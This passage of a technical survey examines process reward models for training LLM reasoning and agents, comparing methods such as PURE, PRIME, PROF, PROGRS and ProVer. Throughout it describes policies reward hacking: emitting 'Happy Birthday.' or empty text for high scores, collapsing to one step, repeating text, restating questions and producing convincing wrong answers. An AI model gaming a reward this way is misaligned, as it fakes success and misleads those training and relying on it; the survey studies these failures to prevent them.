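All three studies present a new scorer that does better in training than the PRMs it is compared with. Researchers have more reason to tune their own method than its rivals, and they are less likely to write a paper about a scorer that reranks well but ruins training. Published comparisons may therefore make success in the two uses look more closely linked than it is.

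### A short training run as a test

A more direct test is to train a policy on the PRM briefly and track the policy's true accuracy. The team would use the policy, algorithm, aggregation rule and KL penalty planned for the full run, because changing any of these can change the result. The training problems would have known answers. The program would record whether the policy's answers match them, but would leave this out of the reward if the aim is to test the PRM alone. At regular intervals, the team would compare the PRM's reward with the policy's accuracy on separate problems. If the reward rises while accuracy stalls or falls, that is a sign of reward hacking, and solution length, the number of steps and the KL divergence can help identify its form.

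Two control runs would make the result easier to interpret. One would use only a verifiable reward for correct answers, to show how much the policy can learn from these problems without a PRM. The other would combine that reward with the PRM's, since a PRM that fails alone might still help in combination. Repeating each run with different random seeds would show how much of any difference is due to chance.

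Earlier failures suggest that the test should last about 100 updates. Cheng and colleagues' policy collapsed at step 25, and *ScalePRM*'s reached the maximum reward within 50 to 100 steps. The settings in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* produce 512 solutions per update, so 100 updates would require about 51,000 solutions, roughly 1% of the number DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The checks need to be frequent, because *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* saved its policies every 50 updates and one run failed before the first save.

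The study's 1.5-billion-parameter policy collapsed after several hundred updates, so a test of 100 updates would still have missed it. A PRM that passes could still fail in a longer run, and the team would have to keep tracking true accuracy throughout. To learn whether tests that take little compute predict training results in general, researchers with no scorer of their own to promote could run the 100-update test on a dozen public PRMs and compare the ranking with those from ProcessBench and best-of-n. They could also rank the PRMs by reward variance, which predicted early training gains better than accuracy did for Razin and colleagues' whole-answer scorers.

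## Which changes make process rewards usable in training?

Clip and Delta kept training stable, but they raised accuracy by only about a point over checking just the final answer. Researchers have since tried larger changes. Some base credit on a solution's worst step, or reward progress towards the answer instead of correctness. Others retrain the scorer while the policy trains, or use the final answer to limit the effect of the step scores.

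### Credit from the worst step

Programs that rerank solutions often use the lowest step score, while reinforcement learning adds the scores up. Cheng and colleagues designed PURE to remove this mismatch by training the policy to raise the lowest score. If a solution has $n$ steps and step $w$ has the lowest score, the return at step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w. \end{cases}$$

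Every step up to and including the worst one therefore gets the worst step's score as its return, because those steps led the policy to the mistake. Later steps get 0, because they don't affect the minimum. The scores are invented, but the wrong step's score is negative, as it would be with Cheng and colleagues' PRM.

| Step | PRM score | Return with the sum | Return with PURE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
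| 1. Correct | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| 2. Wrong | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| 3. Sound arithmetic that rests on step 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

Padding a solution with extra steps can't raise the return the way it does when rewards are summed, because an extra step changes the return only if it becomes the new worst step. However, PURE also discourages the correct first step, much as an outcome reward does when the final answer is wrong.

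PURE needs no new training algorithm. The program multiplies each score by a weight that is largest for the lowest score, then adds up the results as usual:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-r_j/T}} \, r_i.$$

Cheng and colleagues used $T = 0.1$, which makes the three scores almost exactly 0, −0.6 and 0. These scores add up to the returns in the last column.

The team trained three models on about 8,000 MATH problems, using verifiable rewards, PRM scores or both. The runs with both rewards had known answers for only a tenth of the problems. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

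| Policy | Untrained | Verifiable rewards | PRM alone | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, leaving out AMC23 | 37.5% | 45.3% | 45.4% | 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

The best result, 53.3%, depends heavily on AMC23, a small set of competition problems. The policy trained with both rewards solved 82.5% of them, compared with 60.0% for each of the other two policies. Without AMC23, its lead over verifiable rewards shrinks from 5.0 points to 0.6. The leads for the other two models are better evidence because they stay at about 3.5 points without AMC23. The figures for all the trained policies are somewhat inflated because the team reported the best saved version of each.

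Using the minimum instead of the sum delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM scores alone, hacking began at step 270 with the minimum and at step 25 with the sum. The policy wrote "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The PRM reads from left to right, so its scores for these texts couldn't take into account that no solution followed. All the PRM-only runs eventually hacked the reward, whereas adding verifiable rewards on a tenth of the problems kept the combined run stable.

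A badly chosen baseline caused another failure. The team tried subtracting the other solutions' average step reward from each step, so a solution with more steps lost more. Suppose two solutions both have a lowest score of 0.5 and the baseline is 0.1. A five-step solution gets 0 after the subtraction, and a one-step solution gets 0.4. The policy learned to write everything as one step. Calculating the baseline for tokens instead of steps removed this incentive.

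Even the combination with verifiable rewards failed when the team doubled the weight of the step rewards. At training step 361, some long, highly repetitive solutions began to reach correct answers, so the answer check rewarded them. Training collapsed four steps later. Giving such solutions no reward didn't help much, because the policy learned kinds of repetition that the detection program couldn't catch.

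Li, Wang and colleagues object in *Step-GRPO* (2026) that using the minimum step score can put too much weight on a detour from which the solution recovers. They instead add a weighted average of the step scores to a reward for the right answer. With this reward, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model improved from 28.7% to 36.7% on AIME 2024, and its answers shrank from about 11,800 tokens to 2,800. But their formula also divides by $\ln(n + e)$, where $n$ is the number of steps, which lowers the highest possible step reward from 0.39 for ten steps to 0.25 for fifty. It is therefore unclear whether the weighting or the length penalty helped.

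### Why progress rewards can leave the best policy unchanged

A correctness score rewards any correct step, even one that only restates the question. A progress reward measures how much a step changes the chance of success, so a restatement gets a reward of about 0.

The idea builds on potential-based shaping, a method from a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. The designer gives every state a number called its potential, $\Phi$. For a language model, a state is the problem plus the text so far. The bonus for moving from state $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ is

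$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

With $\gamma = 1$, the bonuses for a solution of $n$ steps telescope, meaning that the intermediate potentials cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} F_t = \Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The starting state $s_0$ is the problem, which is the same for every solution. If all finished solutions have a potential of 0, they all receive the same total bonus, $-\Phi(s_0)$. The bonuses then can't change which solution gets the highest total reward, so the best policy stays the same even if the potentials are poor estimates. Good potentials can still speed up learning by giving the policy earlier feedback on whether a step helped.

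This guarantee depends on the final potential. If the potential is a PRM's score and the program keeps the last score, the total bonus is that score minus a constant, and the policy can raise it by producing an ending that the PRM scores too highly. If the potential is the exact chance of success, it ends at 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it matches a verifiable reward.

### Progress under a second policy

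Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, trained process advantage verifiers to predict progress. They measure it with a second policy $\mu$, which they call the prover:

$$A^{\mu}(s_t, a_t) = Q^{\mu}(s_t, a_t) - V^{\mu}(s_t).$$

Here the prover's chance of eventually reaching the right answer is $V^{\mu}$ before step $a_t$ and $Q^{\mu}$ after it. In training, each step's credit is $Q^{\pi} + \alpha A^{\mu}$, where $Q^{\pi}$ is the chance of success after the step for the policy being trained, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the progress bonus $A^{\mu}$.

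Measuring progress with the trained policy itself would add nothing, because the credit would become

$$Q^{\pi} + \alpha A^{\pi} = (1+\alpha)\,Q^{\pi} - \alpha V^{\pi}.$$

The last term is the same whichever step the policy writes next, so it doesn't affect the average update. The remaining term is the ordinary outcome credit multiplied by $1 + \alpha$.

A useful prover must distinguish between the policy's steps. Suppose the policy succeeds 20% of the time after step A and 40% after step B. A prover that makes $K$ attempts and keeps a correct one, if any, succeeds with probability $1 - (1-p)^K$, where $p$ is the policy's success rate after the step.

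| Prover | Success after A | Success after B | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| Best of 4 | 0.590 | 0.870 | 0.280 |
| Best of 32 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.001 |

The strongest prover succeeds after either step and a very weak one fails after both, so neither is useful for comparing the steps. In Setlur and colleagues' search experiments with a 2-billion-parameter policy, a best-of-4 prover worked better than best-of-2 or best-of-32. In reinforcement learning, a 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for policies with 2 and 9 billion parameters, although both policies soon outperformed it.

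Policies trained with progress rewards were over 7 points more accurate than policies trained on outcome rewards alone, and reached the same accuracy in about a sixth of the training iterations. They also solved more problems at least once when given up to 128 attempts. With 64 or more attempts, the outcome-trained policies solved fewer problems than the original fine-tuned model, probably because their solutions had become too similar. Setlur and colleagues argue that progress rewards improve exploration because a useful step can earn credit even in a solution that fails.

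They also tried rewarding the chance of success itself, using strong provers, but the policies learned only to rephrase the question. A strong prover can still solve the rephrased problem, so each restatement earns a high reward without making progress.

The shaping guarantee doesn't fully apply to this method. Each step gets only its own progress bonus, not those of later steps, so the bonuses don't cancel. If each step also got the later bonuses, exact progress rewards would have the same average effect as an outcome reward. Setlur and colleagues instead prove that an update can improve the policy when the prover clearly distinguishes between the policy's steps and doesn't disagree too strongly with the policy about which are good.

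### Does theory favour step labels?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that maximising the sum of exact progress rewards under any fixed policy $\mu$ gives the same best policy as maximising the true reward. This holds because a policy's expected total progress equals its own success rate minus $\mu$'s, and $\mu$'s success rate is constant.

They also proved that summing the chances of success can favour the wrong policy. In an invented two-step example, policy $\mu$ chooses openings A and B equally often. After A, the right second step guarantees success, but $\mu$ chooses it only 20% of the time. After B, the chance of success is 70% whatever follows. The chance of success for $\mu$ at the start is therefore 45%.

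| | Opening A, then the right step | Opening B, then any step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True success rate | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Sum of success chances | 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2 | 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 |
| Sum of progress | −0.25 + 0.80 = 0.55 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 |

The sum of success chances is higher for B, even though A can always succeed, while the sum of progress is higher for A by exactly the difference in true success rates. Progress rewards are still open to scoring errors. When the estimate of progress is learned, the possible loss grows with the number of steps and with how poorly the scorer's data covers the text that policies might write.

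Their main theorem asks whether learning from a fixed dataset is easier with a true reward for each step than with only the total for each solution. Given the totals $R$, a program can choose step rewards whose sums match them as closely as possible:

$$\hat r = \arg\min_r \sum_{(\tau, R)} \Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h, a_h) - R\Big)^2.$$

An algorithm designed for step rewards can then use these estimates. With high probability, the error in a policy's estimated success is at most proportional to

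$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C}{N}},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps and $N$ the number of solutions. The coverage number $C$ is the largest factor by which the policy makes any step in any state more likely than it was in the data. Jia and colleagues conclude that learning from outcomes is no harder than learning from step rewards, apart from factors that grow polynomially with $H$. They suspect that any larger gap in practice comes from the algorithms.

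This is weaker evidence against PRMs than it may seem. A polynomial factor can matter in practice, and under this bound doubling the number of steps can require eight times as much data. Coverage is also a problem for language models. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that, because each state contains all the text so far, covering every state at the token level is about as hard as covering every full solution. Finally, the theorem assumes a fixed dataset, whereas most of the training described here generates new solutions as the policy changes.

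*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives an advantage for step labels in a model of checking reasoning. A learner given only outcome labels must work out which of $n$ steps went wrong, so it needs about $n/\ln n$ times as many examples as one given step labels. This factor is 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. The two results are compatible because the factor grows more slowly than $n$.

### A scorer that learns during the run

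DeepSeek objected that reasoning steps are hard to define, that good step labels are hard to get, and that retraining a PRM takes a lot of compute. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) addresses all three problems with PRIME. Its scorer rates every token, learns from final answers alone, and trains on solutions the policy generates anyway.

The scorer is itself a language model, $\pi_\varphi$. Its reward for a solution $y$ compares the probability it assigns to the text with the probability under a frozen reference model:

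$$r_\varphi(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\varphi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi_\varphi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}.$$

The sum follows because the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Training raises the total for right solutions and lowers it for wrong ones. Each term in the sum then serves as the reward for one token, without any token or step labels. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) introduced this kind of reward and found that adding *Math-Shepherd*'s step labels brought no further improvement.

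Cui and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05. The scorer gives a solution a 90% probability of being right when the total reward is 2.2, which means it assigns the text $e^{44}$ times the probability that the reference model does. Over 600 tokens, that is an average increase of only about 8% in each token's probability.

One round works as follows:

1. The policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems.
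2. A program checks the answers, or runs tests on code, and removes problems that are too easy or too hard.
3. The scorer rates every token and then trains on the same solutions, using the results of the check as labels.
4. The program calculates the returns from token rewards and outcomes separately, adds them and updates the policy.

Cui and colleagues describe the token rewards as a form of potential-based shaping, with the running total as the potential. These rewards add up to the scorer's rating of the whole solution, not to a constant. They leave the best policy unchanged only if the highest-rated solutions also have the best outcomes, so the scorer has to stay accurate as the policy changes.

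The experiment started with a 7-billion-parameter model that averaged 28.8% on five mathematics and two coding benchmarks. The table shows its average after 240 training steps with each of four algorithms. Unlike REINFORCE, RLOO compares each solution's reward with the average reward for the other solutions to the same problem.

| Algorithm | Outcome reward alone | With PRIME |
| --- | --- | --- |
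| RLOO | 36.9% | 41.0% |
| PPO | 35.8% | 39.4% |
| REINFORCE | 36.0% | 37.8% |
| GRPO | 36.1% | 37.8% |

PRIME helped in all four cases, though the gain with RLOO may be partly luck. The policy trained with RLOO and PRIME averaged 36.8% after 80 steps, 36.5% after 160 and 41.0% after 240, so a single measurement can be a few points off. PRIME still had a 3.7% advantage in a longer comparison of 800 steps.

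To test whether the updates mattered, the team trained a scorer on 500,000 extra solutions and then kept it fixed. At first it was highly accurate at telling right solutions from wrong ones, but it became less accurate as the policy changed. When they updated the same scorer during training, its accuracy rose and the policy did better. The best results came from a scorer that started as a copy of the initial policy, with no separate training beforehand. It initially gave every token a reward of 0 and learned only from the policy's current solutions.

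A larger scorer didn't help. For a policy with 7 billion parameters, scorers with 3, 7 and 14 billion gave average accuracies of 32.0%, 32.6% and 31.8%. Keeping the scorer up to date seems to matter more than its size.

Other training choices can matter as much as PRIME's token rewards. Cheng and colleagues list the released PRIME model at 48.9% on their five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 48.3% for their own policy trained on verifiable rewards alone. Both started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the training data and settings differed. PRIME also needs a known answer or tests for every problem, so it doesn't help with tasks that a program can't check.

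### Step scores that only choose the training examples

PROF, the method in *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025), uses the PRM's score to choose which solutions to train on, not as a reward. Suppose the policy generates five correct solutions and three wrong ones, and PROF will keep four. It keeps the two correct solutions with the highest average step scores and two wrong ones, chosen either at random or by lowest score. GRPO then trains the policy on these four using only the outcome reward.

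A wrong answer can't earn a positive reward just by containing impressive steps. The program ranks right and wrong solutions separately to keep similar numbers of each, which gives GRPO the clearest contrast. The ranking also penalises solutions with only one step or too many steps.

The method targets solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. Ye and colleagues had Claude judge solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found flawed reasoning in 26.3% of those with the right answer. Discarding the half with the lowest step scores removed 65.9% of the flawed ones. Discarding half at random would have removed 50%, so the PRM helped only moderately. About 18% of the remaining solutions would still have flawed reasoning.

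PROF beat the baselines by almost 2% with equal compute and equal numbers of solutions per problem. Repeated selection can still favour a style that the PRM overrates, because solutions in that style will pass the filter more often in every round. But those solutions get a positive reward only when their answers are right.

### Step scores that rank the wrong answers

Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, keep the step scores in the reward but limit their effect on wrong answers. Their method, PROGRS, gives each solution an overall process score $S_i$. If the answer is wrong, the program subtracts the average score of all the wrong solutions to that problem:

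$$\tilde S_i = \begin{cases} S_i & \text{if the answer is right} \\ S_i - \mathrm{mean}(S_{\text{wrong}}) & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases} \qquad A_i = A_i^{\text{outcome}} + \lambda \tilde S_i.$$

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5 and one of four solutions is right, so the three wrong ones each have an outcome advantage of −0.58.

| Process score of the wrong solution | Advantage without centring | Advantage with centring |
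| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | −0.23 | −0.48 |
| 0.6 | −0.28 | −0.53 |
| 0.2 | −0.48 | −0.73 |

Without centring, the step scores give every wrong solution a bonus that offsets much of the penalty for being wrong, which makes wrong answers more likely. Centring removes this effect, so the scores only rank the wrong solutions against each other. This changes the average update, so the paper can't be right that centring makes the updates less noisy without changing them on average.

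The team tested PROGRS on a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with a 7-billion-parameter PRM and eight solutions per problem. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 68.4% with outcome rewards alone, 67.8% with uncentred step scores added, and 74.9% with centred ones. On some other benchmarks, adding uncentred scores did not lower accuracy.

Centring gives little protection on problems where every solution is wrong, because the PRM's ranking alone then determines the update. The policy may learn from a promising attempt, but it may also learn to write more convincing wrong answers, as Tiwari and colleagues' policy did.

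### Gains at equal compute

Running a scorer uses computation that an outcome-only run could use for more solutions or more updates. In PRIME's own tests, a training step took 680 seconds with PRIME and 531 seconds without it, an increase of 28%. But PRIME reached the same training reward in 40% as many steps, so it took about half the time overall.

A rough count of arithmetic allows a similar comparison for other methods. If generating a token takes one unit of arithmetic, training on it takes about three more, and scoring it with a PRM of the same size takes another. PURE's updates with a 7-billion-parameter policy and PRM therefore take about 25% more arithmetic than updates without a PRM. Cheng and colleagues' PRM-based runs reached a given accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30% of the steps needed without a PRM, which would take a little under 40% of the arithmetic.

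The scorer in the PROGRS experiment was almost five times as large as the policy, so scoring more than doubled the compute used for each solution. An outcome-only run with 16 solutions per problem is therefore a fairer comparison than one with eight. It averaged 31.5% over six benchmarks, compared with 35.6% for PROGRS with eight. This comparison leaves out the work of labelling data and training the PRM beforehand.

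| Method | Policy, in billions of parameters | Gain over outcome rewards alone | Cost of the comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PURE with verifiable rewards | 1.5 to 7 | 2.7 to 5.0 points | About 25% more per update at 7 billion |
| Process advantage verifiers | 2 and 9 | More than 7 points | Scorer's cost left out |
| PRIME with RLOO | 7 | 4.1 points | 28% more time per step |
| PROF | 1.5 and 7 | Almost 2% | Equal compute |
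| PROGRS | 1.5 | 4.1 points | Roughly equal arithmetic |
| PROGRS | 7 | −0.5 points | Scorer's cost left out |

The gains come from different benchmarks and training recipes, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The last row compares PROGRS, with eight solutions per problem, to the better of two outcome-only runs. PROGRS did better on MATH-500 (81.5% against 77.3%) but worse on AMC 2023 (57.0% against 66.0%). Its advantage at 1.5 billion parameters may therefore not carry over to larger policies.

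None of these comparisons used a policy with more than 9 billion parameters. Cui and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model with PRIME, but reported no outcome-only run for comparison. Almost all the benchmarks are mathematics problems with short answers that a program can check. On PRIME's two coding benchmarks, the gains with RLOO were 2.8 and 0.8 points.

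## Where are step scores used in training now?

In 2025 and 2026, researchers extended step scores to agents that take many actions and to problems that the policy can't yet solve. In several of these projects, the scorer has a smaller role than before. It chooses training examples or steps to test, and a check that is harder to exploit determines the credit.

### Search that produces training data

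A PRM can influence training by helping to select the solutions a policy is trained on, without scoring the policy's new outputs. Uesato and colleagues used a PRM this way in expert iteration, and a 2025 method called rStar-Math did the same on a much larger scale.

According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), rStar-Math started from 747,000 mathematics problems and used Monte Carlo tree search to generate solutions. Each step combined an explanation with Python code, which the system ran. rStar-Math trained both the policy and the PRM on the results, then used the improved pair for the next search. After four rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 90.0% on MATH and solved 8 of 15 AIME problems (53.3%). The model still searched with its PRM during these tests, so the scores don't measure how much the policy alone had improved.

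DeepSeek's attempt at a similar cycle failed because its value model couldn't judge steps well enough. In rStar-Math, running the code provides evidence that doesn't depend on the PRM, but it catches only some mistakes. For example, in the class-average problem, the wrong expression 80 × 21 + 90 × 8 + 100 runs without an error and returns 2,500, so only a comparison with the known answer would expose the mistake.

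*PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) used search to produce comparisons between steps. Its policy answers questions by looking up documents, so a step can fail because the reasoning is wrong or because the documents don't support it. The policy can also run a useless document search and then guess the right answer. The PRM writes a short rationale and then accepts or rejects the step, considering both the logic and the evidence.

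The tree search values each step $s$ as

$$V(s) = \bar{Q}(s) + \alpha\,\hat{r}(s),$$

where $\hat{r}(s)$ is the PRM's verdict, 0 or 1, and $\bar{Q}(s)$ is the average value of what the search found after that step. Finished answers count according to how well their words match the reference answer. Values shrink with depth, which discourages padding. When two possible next steps differ enough in value, the better one becomes the "chosen" step $y^+$ and the worse one the "rejected" step $y^-$.

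Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains the policy on these pairs by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the policy's preference for the chosen step over the rejected one grows relative to the reference model's. No scorer runs during this stage.

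The search produced 15,877 pairs from 5,000 questions. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained on them matched the reference answer exactly on 34.5% of questions, averaged over five benchmarks. When the search used only final answers, without the PRM, the figure was 32.7%. The PRM added 2.0 points on PopQA, whose questions need only one search, and 0.2 points on MuSiQue, the hardest of the multi-search benchmarks. The evidence is therefore mixed for Kim and colleagues' suggestion that the PRM is particularly useful for questions that need several searches.

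PRO-Step limits reward hacking by collecting its data only once. The PRM never scores anything that the trained policy writes, so training can't reward new text that the PRM overrates. Bad training pairs can still lower accuracy, which fell by 10.7 points on average when the researchers added steps rewritten in response to the PRM's criticism. The rewritten steps no longer resembled the policy's usual way of searching, and a filter based on final answers didn't detect the difference.

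### How repeated rounds add up

Repeated rounds of search and training optimize the policy against a scorer much more strongly than a single search does. Suppose each round keeps the best of 8 solutions by PRM score, and training teaches the policy to reproduce the kept solutions perfectly. Each sample in the second round is then equivalent to the best of 8 from the original policy, so the best of 8 such samples is equivalent to the best of 64. After $k$ rounds of best-of-$n$, each sample from the policy is equivalent to the best of $n^k$ samples from the original policy.

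The last column of the table tracks a worthless text that the original policy writes once in 10,000 samples and that gets the PRM's highest score.

| Rounds of best-of-8 | Equivalent single search | Limit on KL divergence (nats) | Share of outputs with the worthless text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Best-of-8 | 1.2 | 0.08% |
| 2 | Best-of-64 | 3.2 | 0.6% |
| 3 | Best-of-512 | 5.2 | 5% |
| 4 | Best-of-4,096 | 7.3 | 34% |
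| 5 | Best-of-32,768 | 9.4 | 96% |

Four rounds need 32 solutions per problem, whereas the equivalent single search needs 4,096. A developer can therefore reach a dangerous level of optimization pressure with little sampling.

Real training copies the kept solutions less exactly than the calculation assumes, and the calculation also assumes that the scorer never changes. Retraining the PRM between rounds, as rStar-Math did, can correct an error before it spreads. Checking final answers helps more, because it can remove a worthless text in every round regardless of its PRM score.

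### Why agents need more than one reward

An agent takes actions, such as running a command or opening a web page, and reads the result of each before choosing the next. If the only reward comes at the end, it takes many attempts to learn how much one useful action helps. Suppose an action raises the chance of success from 50% to 51%. Even after about 5,000 attempts with the action and 5,000 without it, the difference in success rates would be only as large as its standard error.

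*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (MiniMax, 2026) describes agents that may take thousands of actions in an attempt of up to 192,000 tokens. The models have 229.9 billion parameters, of which 9.8 billion are active for any one token. MiniMax gives them a reward at each step with three parts:

$$r_t = \alpha\, r_t^{\text{process}} + \beta\, r_t^{\text{speed}} + r_t^{\text{perf}}.$$

The agent earns the performance reward $r_t^{\text{perf}}$ for succeeding at the task, and a larger speed reward for finishing sooner relative to a reference time. MiniMax's examples of process rewards mostly concern form. The agent loses reward for mixing languages or writing a malformed tool call, and gains reward for well-structured intermediate reasoning. These rewards differ from a PRM's judgement of whether a step is correct.

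The advantage at step $t$ of attempt $i$ is the sum of the remaining rewards minus a baseline $B_i$:

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \sum_{p=t}^{T} r_p - B_i.$$

A sum of this kind led to padding in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Penalties for bad form don't encourage padding, because an extra action with no faults earns nothing, but a bonus for good structure could. If the bonus were 0.001 per action and a success were worth 1, then 2,000 actions would earn twice as much as a success. The speed reward discourages padding, since extra actions usually take time. MiniMax doesn't publish the reward weights or explain how it recognises well-structured reasoning, so the size of the risk is hard to judge.

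MiniMax says the process rewards substantially improved credit assignment, but it doesn't report a run without them. It reports with-and-without comparisons for other design choices, including whether the model's earlier reasoning stays in its context. Scores on BrowseComp, a test of web research, rose by 33.8 points between M2 and M2.7, but MiniMax links its largest gains to new kinds of training data. The results show that a large model can train successfully with step-level rewards, but they don't establish that the rewards helped.

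Forge, the system that runs this training, treats each call to the model as a separate training example made up of the call's input and output text. An agent program can therefore shorten or rewrite the model's context between calls, and the rewards still add up over the whole attempt.

Forge also controls the order in which attempts enter training. Some attempts take seconds and others take hours, so training on whichever finished first would fill the early batches with short, easy tasks. Forge instead takes finished attempts only from a moving window that covers, for example, the first 30% of the queue.

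### One yes-or-no question per action

A general-purpose model can score an agent's actions without any training as a PRM. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, used Jev 1.13, a closed model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. After each attempt, their method, DM-PRM, asks whether each step made progress towards completing the task. If $p$ is the probability of "yes", the step's credit and new advantage are

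$$c = \frac{p - \mu}{\max(\sigma,\, 0.1)}, \qquad A = A^{\text{RL}} + w\,c,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the probabilities for all attempts at the same task. $A^{\text{RL}}$ is the advantage from the ordinary training method, and $w$ sets the weight of the step credit. Each action gets its own credit but none for later actions, so a long attempt doesn't accumulate step rewards.

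The DM-PRM experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, trained on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator, and on shopping tasks in WebShop, a simulated online store. DM-PRM was added to GRPO and to two variants, GiGPO and GraphGPO, which derive step-level credit by comparing attempts that pass through the same situation. The table gives success rates without and with DM-PRM.

| Training method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
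| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 66.3% → 90.0% | 63.7% → 92.9% | 59.1% → 72.2% |
| GiGPO | 86.3% → 91.3% | 86.6% → 93.5% | 66.1% → 69.6% |
| GraphGPO | 88.6% → 94.0% | 88.3% → 93.6% | 73.8% → 75.9% |

GRPO gained the most because it does not assign credit to individual steps. In the first round of training, all eight attempts failed on 9 of the 16 household tasks and 14 of the 16 shopping tasks, so the outcomes on those tasks gave GRPO nothing to learn from. The decision model could still distinguish useful steps, such as opening a fridge that might contain the required food, from commands that had no effect.

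In the shopping task, the untrained agent usually bought the wrong product, so purchases scored only 0.08 on average, compared with 0.46 for searches and 0.20 for all steps. Subtracting the overall average gave purchases negative credit and searches positive credit, which discouraged buying. In a trial run, purchases fell from 39 to 23 per 128 attempts within three iterations. Fan and colleagues fixed this by comparing purchases only with other purchases and searches only with other searches.

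They also tried replacing the decision model with a simple rule that gave 1 to any valid action that had an effect and wasn't a repeat, and 0 to all others. The policy learned to look around and check its inventory, which satisfied the rule without advancing the task. After 60 iterations, it succeeded in 11.4% of tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 37.1% for plain GRPO and 72.1% with DM-PRM. Each figure comes from one run, but the gaps are large.

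The decision model reads a log of actions and results that omits the policy's reasoning, so the policy has little opportunity to raise its score with persuasive writing. The log also includes whether the attempt succeeded. In the first 25 iterations of one run, failed attempts almost never had a higher average score than the typical successful one. The high success rates after 150 iterations suggest that serious reward hacking didn't develop later either.

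Scoring added less than 2% to training time and cost about $19 per ALFWorld run. But the paper's title is too strong for results from one small policy in two simulated environments.

### Testing a judge's guess

*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProVer, a method that uses a language model to choose which actions to examine, but not how much credit to give them. ProVer applies to tasks on which at least one but fewer than half of the policy's eight attempts succeed.

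1. A judge compares a successful attempt with the failed ones and proposes a segment of up to four turns that may explain the difference.
2. The program restores the environment to its state just before the segment, and the policy makes eight fresh attempts from there.
3. The program does the same from the state just after the segment.
4. If the success rate is higher after the segment than before it, the program adds the difference to the advantage of every token in the segment.

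For example, if two of the eight attempts from before the segment succeed and six of the eight from after it succeed, the bonus is 0.5. If two of the eight attempts in the original group succeeded, the successful attempt containing the segment has an advantage of 0.75, so tokens in the segment get 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25.

The table gives average scores over ALFWorld, WebShop and a question-answering task that requires searching through documents.

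| Method | 2-billion-parameter policy | 4-billion-parameter policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 54.1% | 60.1% |
| GRPO with as many extra attempts as ProVer | 53.6% | 59.8% |
| Credit directly from a language model's judgements | 54.3% | 62.3% |
| ProVer with random segments | – | 59.7% |
| ProVer | 59.4% | 64.4% |

Sampling continuations around random segments didn't help, so the judge's choice of segments matters. On the question-answering task, the judge's segments led to a bonus 62.5% of the time, compared with 19.5% for random ones. Replacing direct judgements with measured outcomes also helped. But the averages come from repeated evaluations, which don't measure how much results would vary between training runs.

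Eight continuations give only a rough estimate of the policy's success rate. If the policy succeeds a quarter of the time both before and after a useless segment, the second estimate will be higher than the first about 39% of the time by chance. ProVer ignores negative differences, so the errors don't cancel out. These errors should still be harder to exploit than a scorer's consistent preference for a phrase, because the policy can't learn to produce lucky continuations.

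ProVer's main practical requirement is a way to restore the environment, which is easy in a simulator but may be impossible on a live website. It also can't help when every attempt fails, a case in which DM-PRM provided a signal that GRPO lacked. ProVer generates 2% to 17% more tokens per update for the larger policy, an increase Jung and colleagues call modest. Training time rose more, by about 10% on ALFWorld and 62% on the question-answering task.

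### Grading proofs

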